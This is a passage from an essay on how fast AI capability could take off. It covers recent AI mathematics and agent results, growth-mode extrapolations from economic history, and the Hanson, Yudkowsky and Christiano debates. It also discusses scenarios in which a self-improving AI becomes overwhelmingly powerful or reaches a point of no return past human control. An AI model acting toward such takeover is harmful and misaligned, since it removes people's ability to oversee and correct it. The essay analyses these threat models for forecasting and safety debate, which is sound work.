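*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates what this could mean if AI produced much better methods. In its extreme example:

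capability = the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T

Here A is the quality of the methods and T is the computing power used in training. If A is 4 and T is 2, capability is 4. Raising A to 100 doesn't change capability, but raising T to 4 increases it to 16. Another explanation for the finding, however, is that researchers developed methods suited to large models because they expected more computing power. If computing power stopped growing, they might look for methods that work better without that growth.

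### Mathematics in autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematical results. In November Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that the proof was first 17.4 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it to 76,000 lines.

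People who followed earlier scores had good reason to expect further progress. Epoch's mathematics index was one of the three records that had sped up by April 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that by early September the model of that name had scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematical problems, and had helped to solve long-standing open problems.

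Benchmark scores could not be used to predict how much more AI would improve, or when. The problems in a benchmark already have known answers, and once a model solves 98% of them, the test can no longer measure further improvement. No score corresponds to solving the Riemann hypothesis, so even a forecaster who correctly extrapolated the scores to 100% would have learned nothing about which open problem would be solved next.

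Open problems are also a selected group, the ones people have tried and failed to solve. A system slightly weaker than the best mathematicians may solve almost none of them, while one slightly stronger may solve many. Steady improvement could therefore produce a sudden increase in results, just as steadily faster aircraft didn't affect the Atlantic speed record until one could cross the ocean. The October release also makes progress look more sudden because it published hundreds of results together, regardless of when the system found them. These effects don't show that the underlying ability grew smoothly, but they mean that the sudden increase in results could have occurred without a jump in ability.

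### From tests to work and output

AI has improved less dramatically at ordinary work than at mathematics. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* measures how often agents complete tasks that OpenAI's own researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents had a higher success rate on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could do at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. Researchers may have begun to hand over harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

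However, a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies a horizon of perhaps three hours, about a ninth of METR's 27. Part of the gap arises because METR times professionals who are new to the project, and Naam cites estimates that an insider could be up to ten times faster. The gap is wider at 80% success because agents sometimes fail even at short jobs. Naam calculates horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, 33 and 41 times shorter than the benchmarks imply. Success also varies with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

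Judgment is even harder to measure. Faisal reports that METR asked models to design tests that METR could use, and that its staff judged none of the tests good enough. The best model came close, however, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below the standard.

OpenAI's researchers still find the agents very valuable. In October the median researcher's daily use was worth $2,400 at list prices, 62% more than in September. Researchers were also asked what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. These answers measure how valuable people think the agents are, which can be a poor guide to output. In a METR trial from early 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on their usual projects when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20%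 faster. Models have improved greatly since then, so the trial is better evidence about self-reports than about current tools.

Economy-wide effects were small when Epoch's index sped up. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records up to 2024. Chatbot users saved about 3% of their working time on average, and the study ruled out average effects larger than 1% on earnings or hours. World output grew by 3.3% in 2024, according to the International Monetary Fund, which is close to its usual rate, so the largest measured change in AI's pace had no visible effect on output that year.

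## Arguments from past transitions to AI

A few years of AI measurements can't show whether a much larger change is coming, so forecasters also argue from older history. Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano have used the same history to make three different forecasts. They disagree mostly about which past events AI resembles, and better data would settle only part of that disagreement.

### Hanson's next growth mode

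Hanson extrapolates from the growth modes themselves:

1. The world economy has grown in a few long modes, each at a roughly constant rate.
2. Each new mode has grown about 150 to 250 times as fast as the one before.
3. Another mode is possible, and it will differ from industry about as much as earlier modes differed from each other.
4. Therefore world output will one day double every week or two, probably starting within the next century.

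The figures come from the CES version of Hanson's model, in which the economy grew 246 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and 144 times as fast under industry as under farming. Hanson takes a third ratio from the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years, 152 times slower than the hunting economy grew. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these three ratios gives doubling times for the next mode of 1.3, 2.3 and 2.1 weeks, respectively.

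This agreement depends on the choice of model. In the model that simply adds four terms, the unnamed term splits the change from farming to industry into two smaller steps. The same method then gives doubling times of 0.05 years (18 days), 0.1 years, 1 year or 4 years, whereas the other model's estimates are all a couple of weeks. The two models fit the past about equally well.

Two or three ratios are also too few to support a precise forecast. If the ratios are random draws from a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, using all three gives a 95% range for the next doubling time of three days to eight weeks. But one of them compares growth in brain size with growth in economic output, and Hanson admits that brain growth is not obviously growth in output. Without that ratio, the range is about fifty minutes to twelve years, so the next growth mode could even be slower than the industrial one.

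Hanson estimates when the next mode will begin by assuming that the industrial mode will last about as long as earlier modes did, measured by growth instead of years. His estimate depends on which kind of growth the modes have in common.

| Model and assumption | Dates from earlier modes of output | Date from brain growth |
|---|---|---|
| CES: each mode adds a similar number of doublings to output | 1976, 1996 | 2072 |
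| CES: each mode's own contribution doubles a similar number of times while it is the largest | 2067, 2075 | 2120 |
| Sum of four terms: each mode adds a similar number of doublings to output | 1963, 2032, 2066 | 2162 |

The dates span two centuries, and three of them have passed.

Hanson also gave an example in which the new mode first has a noticeable effect in 2041. That year it raises the world's growth rate by 6%, for example from 4% to 4.24%. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years up to 2040. The change in 2041 would be almost useless as a warning, since the much larger change in Britain's growth after 1822 would have taken about thirty years to detect.

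*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints a 2008 exchange in which Yudkowsky asked Hanson how confident he was that the pattern would continue. Hanson put the chance that it would not at between a quarter and a half. Yudkowsky replied that nobody had explained why the transitions happened or why they resembled each other. House prices also rose for years and then fell, and the fall did not even require a change in how the housing market works.

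### Breaks that no trend foretold

Yudkowsky drew a different lesson from the past:

1. A trend describes what some process produces, so a forecaster can rely on it only while the process stays the same.
2. The process that searches for better designs has changed before. The first replicator started natural selection, and human brains later began to design things by thinking. Nobody could have foreseen these changes by extending earlier trends.
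3. An AI that improves its own design would change the search process again.
4. Therefore past growth rates say little about how fast such an AI would improve, and it might go from weak to overwhelmingly powerful with little warning.

Yudkowsky thinks output is the wrong thing to measure. Suppose someone had removed several tons of the earliest replicators and put a few dozen modern cells in their place. The total mass of life would have fallen, but evolution would have jumped ahead by billions of years. The cells would soon have multiplied enough to replace the lost mass.

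Moore's law, in its original sense of steady progress in computer chips, illustrates the first premise. Human engineers produced that trend while thinking at human speed. If minds a million times faster took over, Yudkowsky would expect progress to speed up, but would not say by how much. He thinks forecasters can rely on detailed calculation for a moon rocket and on the record of similar projects for an ordinary building project, but for something really new they can only reason about causes and reach loose conclusions.

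Feedback is the most important cause in this argument. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) use a nuclear reactor as an example. If each neutron produces an average of 0.999 new ones, a single neutron leads to a chain of about 1,000 before the reaction dies out. If the average is 1.001, the number of neutrons grows about 22,000-fold over 10,000 generations, so a difference of only 0.2% determines whether the reaction dies out or grows. An AI's ability to improve itself might cross a similar threshold, although the speed of growth would still depend on how long each round of improvement takes.

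Hanson had three main answers. The first was that every comparison ignores some details, so a comparison should be judged by whether the details it keeps suit its purpose. A hammer's weight and volume matter for carrying it in a toolbox, for example, while its colour matters for hanging it on a wall. He said thousands of economists had tested the concepts of growth theory on many cases over decades, whereas Yudkowsky had developed the concept of "optimization" largely alone. Yudkowsky replied that putting brains, farming, industry and AI in one category almost assumes the conclusion.

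Hanson's second answer was the case of Douglas Engelbart, a computer scientist who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. This looked like an ideal start for runaway improvement, but the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky found the comparison with a self-improving AI baffling. The case shows that a real feedback loop can still be weak. But Engelbart's tools left nearly all the thinking to people, so it is weaker evidence about a system that does the thinking itself.

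Finally, Hanson argued that later transitions had been less winner-takes-all than earlier ones. The first form of life seems to have eliminated every rival, while farming and industry spread to many groups because people could copy them. Copying should also limit any one AI project's lead.

Hanson gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly become overwhelmingly powerful, and thought Yudkowsky's figure was above 10%. Events since then have not closely followed either account. Both expected AI to come from hand-written programs or from computer copies of human brains, but today's systems learn from data. Several companies compete closely, as Hanson would have expected. However, one kind of model has proved useful for many tasks, which Yudkowsky counts as evidence against Hanson's belief in specialised systems.

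### Apes and humans

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* notes that the human brain, Yudkowsky's second break, has become the usual evidence for sudden change. The argument is that human brains differ only modestly from those of chimpanzees, yet humans have transformed the planet and chimpanzees have not. Since AI is also a kind of intelligence, a modest improvement in its design could have a similarly large effect. On this view, a company might go suddenly from a system of little practical use to one that can take over the world.

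Christiano replies that evolution selected animals for how many descendants they left, and that the ability to do science and produce technology was a side effect. A measure that nobody is trying to improve can change abruptly. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every system as useful as they can, so they would turn the AI equivalent of a chimpanzee into something useful long before they reached the equivalent of a human. The technology records give this some support, since features of products jumped far more often than measures of their economic value.

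Yudkowsky accepts that the aims differ but thinks the example is still evidence about how intelligence works. Evolution changes genes slowly, so a fairly small number of genetic changes must have been enough to turn an ape into an animal that could learn almost anything. The brain that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals could also design a nuclear power station. If a design this general exists, AI developers might find it suddenly, whatever they had been aiming for.

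Christiano's reply depends on two claims, which *Continuing the takeoffs debate* separates. The first is that human progress would have been smoother if evolution had selected for culture all along. The second is that developers will keep finding whatever makes AI more capable. Developers look for such improvements, but they can miss simple ones for years. The transformer was one such improvement, and its benefits arrived gradually because companies were still buying the computing power it needed. If developers found a similar design now, when they already own vast amounts of computing power, they might get much of the benefit at once.

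Even the break in progress that came with humans took hundreds of thousands of years. Toolmakers probably relied on cumulative culture by 600,000 years ago, but farming began only about 10,000 years ago. Most of humanity's effect on the planet came later still, without a new kind of brain. This supports Christiano's view that capability has to accumulate before it transforms anything. However, it is weak evidence about how long AI would take, because people can copy a trained AI in minutes and run many copies at once.

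### Doubling in four years before doubling in one

Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff starts from competition between companies:

1. Before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly weaker one.
2. The weaker one will already be valuable enough to transform much of the economy.
3. Companies will invest heavily in it and put it to use as soon as it pays.
4. Therefore world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

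Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. At 3%, output takes 23 years to double.

Yudkowsky grants the first premise but rejects the second. None of the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes flew under power, so there was no version that flew 80% slower than their first successful aircraft. No earlier digital currency had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Yudkowsky also doubts that companies could deploy AI quickly, because regulation limits so much of the economy. If researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, an AI that does it in an hour will hardly speed up the vaccine's release.

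Christiano answers that such jumps happen in fields where few people have been working. He argues that AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that beat the best human Go players, arrived ahead of the trend because a large laboratory had entered a field of small teams. He says nobody should expect such an easy win in an industry that has already spent trillions of dollars. Yudkowsky thought investment on that scale was unlikely before the end of the world. AI companies and their suppliers now invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, which is closer to what Christiano expected.

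Yudkowsky came closer than Christiano in one forecast about the speed of AI progress. In 2022 Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. This is only modest evidence, because both thought the result unlikely, and a forecaster can believe in smooth progress and still underestimate its pace.

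Has history obeyed Christiano's rule? AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) checked a general version, under which output never doubles in n years unless it has already doubled within 4n years. There were two apparent exceptions:

- Output doubled in the 1,000 years from 4000 to 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years.
- Output probably doubled in the 6,000 years from 10,000 to 4000 BC without an earlier doubling in 24,000 years.

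Both exceptions fall in the early millennia of farming, where the data are worst, and the second also depends on extrapolating from a few even earlier figures. Industrialisation fits the rule comfortably. In Christiano's list of doublings since the year 0, none took less than a third as long as the one before. Christiano has accepted that the start of farming may have been about as abrupt as these exceptions suggest, but expects better data to make it look less abrupt.

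### Smooth growth that fails the test

Christiano has become less confident in a slow takeoff. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance. In a later comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, he raised this to between 40% and 50%. Most of that probability is for cases that only just fail the test for a slow takeoff, and he gives less than 10% to a really sudden change.

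The comment includes a simple model of why the odds could rise without any expectation of a jump. Suppose AI can replace people perfectly, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Human output grows by 3% a year, and AI output grows by a constant factor each year. The table shows what happens before the first year in which total output doubles.

| Yearly growth of AI output | AI output relative to human output when that year begins | Growth of total output over the previous four years |
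|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 97% | 2.2-fold |
| 4-fold | 49% | 1.7-fold |
| 10-fold | 12% | 1.3-fold |

Takeoff is slow in the first row and fast in the others, but AI output grows exponentially in all three. Christiano's criterion therefore doesn't distinguish smooth progress from jumps. In this model, whether takeoff counts as fast depends on whether AI output grows by much more than threefold a year.

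Christiano lists reasons why the true path could differ. Three would slow takeoff: AI and people may work better together than apart, factories and computers take time to build, and investment cannot keep multiplying forever. But AI companies might use most of their systems for AI research, which would speed up progress before the wider economy changed much. Christiano thinks a slow takeoff is very likely if AI's revenue reaches tens of trillions of dollars before it transforms the economy.

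Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, objects in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that output may be the wrong measure to watch. He argues that the important date for safety is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI. Output rises only after companies widely adopt a technology, and an AI that was good at hacking, persuasion or weapons research might bring about the point of no return before then.

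Kokotajlo uses European conquest as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and controlled many of the world's sea routes, although world output had not yet clearly departed from its earlier trend. One reply was that growth was already unusually fast by 1700, so a careful observer would have had some warning. Kokotajlo answered that the essay used that date because the outcome was already largely settled when the acceleration first became visible. Conquest is an imperfect parallel because it took two centuries and disease did much of the damage in the Americas. The argument doesn't depend on the parallel, though, because nothing guarantees that the abilities that raise output will arrive before the ones that threaten control.

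### Choosing a clock

A forecaster might count how often transitions have happened instead of arguing about their causes. In the CES version of Hanson's model, output doubled about 8.9 times under hunting, 7.6 times under farming and 9.2 times under industry. Two transitions in about 26 doublings is a rate of roughly 8% per doubling. The estimate is much lower if the forecaster counts years instead, because the two transitions happened over two million years. At 3% growth the next doubling takes 23 years, and the chance of a transition in that time is about 0.002%.

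The two answers differ by a factor of more than 3,000, though they use the same events. Other clocks are just as easy to defend. For example, a forecaster might count births, because people make inventions. The Population Reference Bureau estimates that about 117 billion people have ever been born, and about 3 billion more will be born in the next 23 years. At a rate of two transitions per 117 billion births, the chance of another transition in those 23 years is about 5%.

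Hanson also suggests that the number of chances to discover a new mode may be proportional to the size of the economy. The expected number of transitions would then depend on how much the world has produced, not on how many years have passed. In an economy that grows exponentially, each doubling period produces about as much as all earlier history combined. If all of history contained two transitions, the next doubling period, 23 years, should contain about two more.

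Some of the clocks fit the dates of the transitions badly. If transitions were equally likely in every year, the chance that both would fall in the last 10,000 of two million years is about 1 in 40,000. If they were equally likely for every unit of output, the transitions came too early rather than too late, since both happened before the world had produced more than a small part of its total output, and none has followed. The clock that counts doublings fits best, because the transitions are spread fairly evenly over the 26 doublings. However, this good fit is less impressive because Hanson's model was chosen to describe the same history.

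Even if a forecaster accepts measuring time in doublings, two transitions are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The usual 95% range runs from about 1% to 28% per doubling. The count is also debatable. Hanson's four-term model has three transitions, which raises the estimate to 12%, while someone who thinks growth accelerated smoothly would count none.

Yudkowsky calls this kind of dispute "reference class tennis" in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. One critic had grouped the idea of an intelligence explosion with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson grouped it with accelerations in growth, which had happened several times. Both could cite historical cases, but they could not determine from those cases which category was right.

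### AI as an ordinary technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed economies over decades. They argue that a new method has little effect until it becomes a reliable product and people and organisations then change how they work. These later stages depend on habits, laws and safety requirements, so faster progress in the laboratory does not speed them up by the same amount.

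Electricity is the standard example of slow adoption. Power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories got less than 5% of their mechanical power from electric motors in 1899. Most of the gains came only when owners redesigned whole factories around the motors, about forty years after the first power stations. Narayanan and Kapoor see similar delays with AI. By August 2024, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

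The British record also supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since steam hardly affected growth for sixty years after Watt's engine. Their argument is good evidence against a sudden rise in world output while AI remains a tool that each business has to learn to use. It is weaker for AI research, because AI companies can adopt their own systems at once. Narayanan and Kapoor expect research to run into bottlenecks too, but these might not take decades to overcome. Slow adoption by ordinary businesses also doesn't rule out the dangers that concern Kokotajlo.

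Historians have broader reasons to distrust long-range analogies. David Cannadine showed in 1984 that accounts of the Industrial Revolution had changed with their writers' concerns. Writers around 1900 stressed poverty, and those between the wars stressed booms and slumps. In the prosperous 1950s and 1960s, economists saw a takeoff into growth that poor countries could copy. After growth faltered in the 1970s, historians described the change as slow and limited. AI forecasters who find explosive acceleration in the Industrial Revolution may also be reflecting the concerns of their own time.

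David Edgerton's *The Shock of the Old* (2006) criticises histories that date a technology by its invention instead of its use. Steam was more important in 1900 than in 1800, although timelines usually place it in the eighteenth century. Any argument that counts transitions has to date them either by the first farm or steam engine or by when most people came to depend on farming or steam, and the spacing between transitions depends on which it uses. Better population or output figures would not settle which date to use.

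### Forecasts of takeoff

Surveys, forecasting platforms and scenario models make less use of the distant past than Hanson did. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 and asked about the argument that, if AI systems did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. A majority thought there was at least about an even chance that the argument was broadly correct. The question described a feedback loop and did not mention farming or industry, so the answers are judgments about AI rather than extrapolations from history.

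The forecasting platform Metaculus has a question on Christiano's criterion, but its odds may lean towards a slow takeoff. When Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to design a bet, they saw that Yudkowsky could not win it until the world was ending. Forecasters who share his view therefore have little reason to take part.

Davidson's estimate that takeoff will last about three years, from 20% to full automation of cognitive tasks, is the middle of a wide range. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* gives Davidson's odds, assuming that AGI arrives by 2100:

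| Length of takeoff | Probability |
|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | about 10% |
| Less than 1 year | about 25% |
| Less than 3 years | about 50% |
| Less than 10 years | about 80% |

Davidson stressed that these odds were still changing and that the shortest case was especially uncertain. The odds come from estimates of computing power, spending and returns to research. The times are short partly because AI should automate AI research before it automates the rest of the economy.

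Later forecasts focus on that early stage. The scenario *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, has AI going from matching the best programmers to far surpassing humans at everything in less than a year. It builds on estimates of how long people alone would take to reach each research milestone and how much AI would speed up the work. Also in 2025, Davidson and a colleague at Forethought estimated that once AI had fully automated research on AI software, there was about a 60% chance that this would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

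All of these forecasts predate METR's late-2026 evidence that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. They would hardly change if farming turned out to have begun abruptly or ancient growth turned out to have been smooth, because their most important numbers come from the last few decades of computing and research. The long record affects them mainly through their starting assumptions. A forecaster who knows that growth has risen more than a hundredfold since early farming will demand less evidence for a prediction of 30% growth than one who believes that growth has always stayed near 3%.
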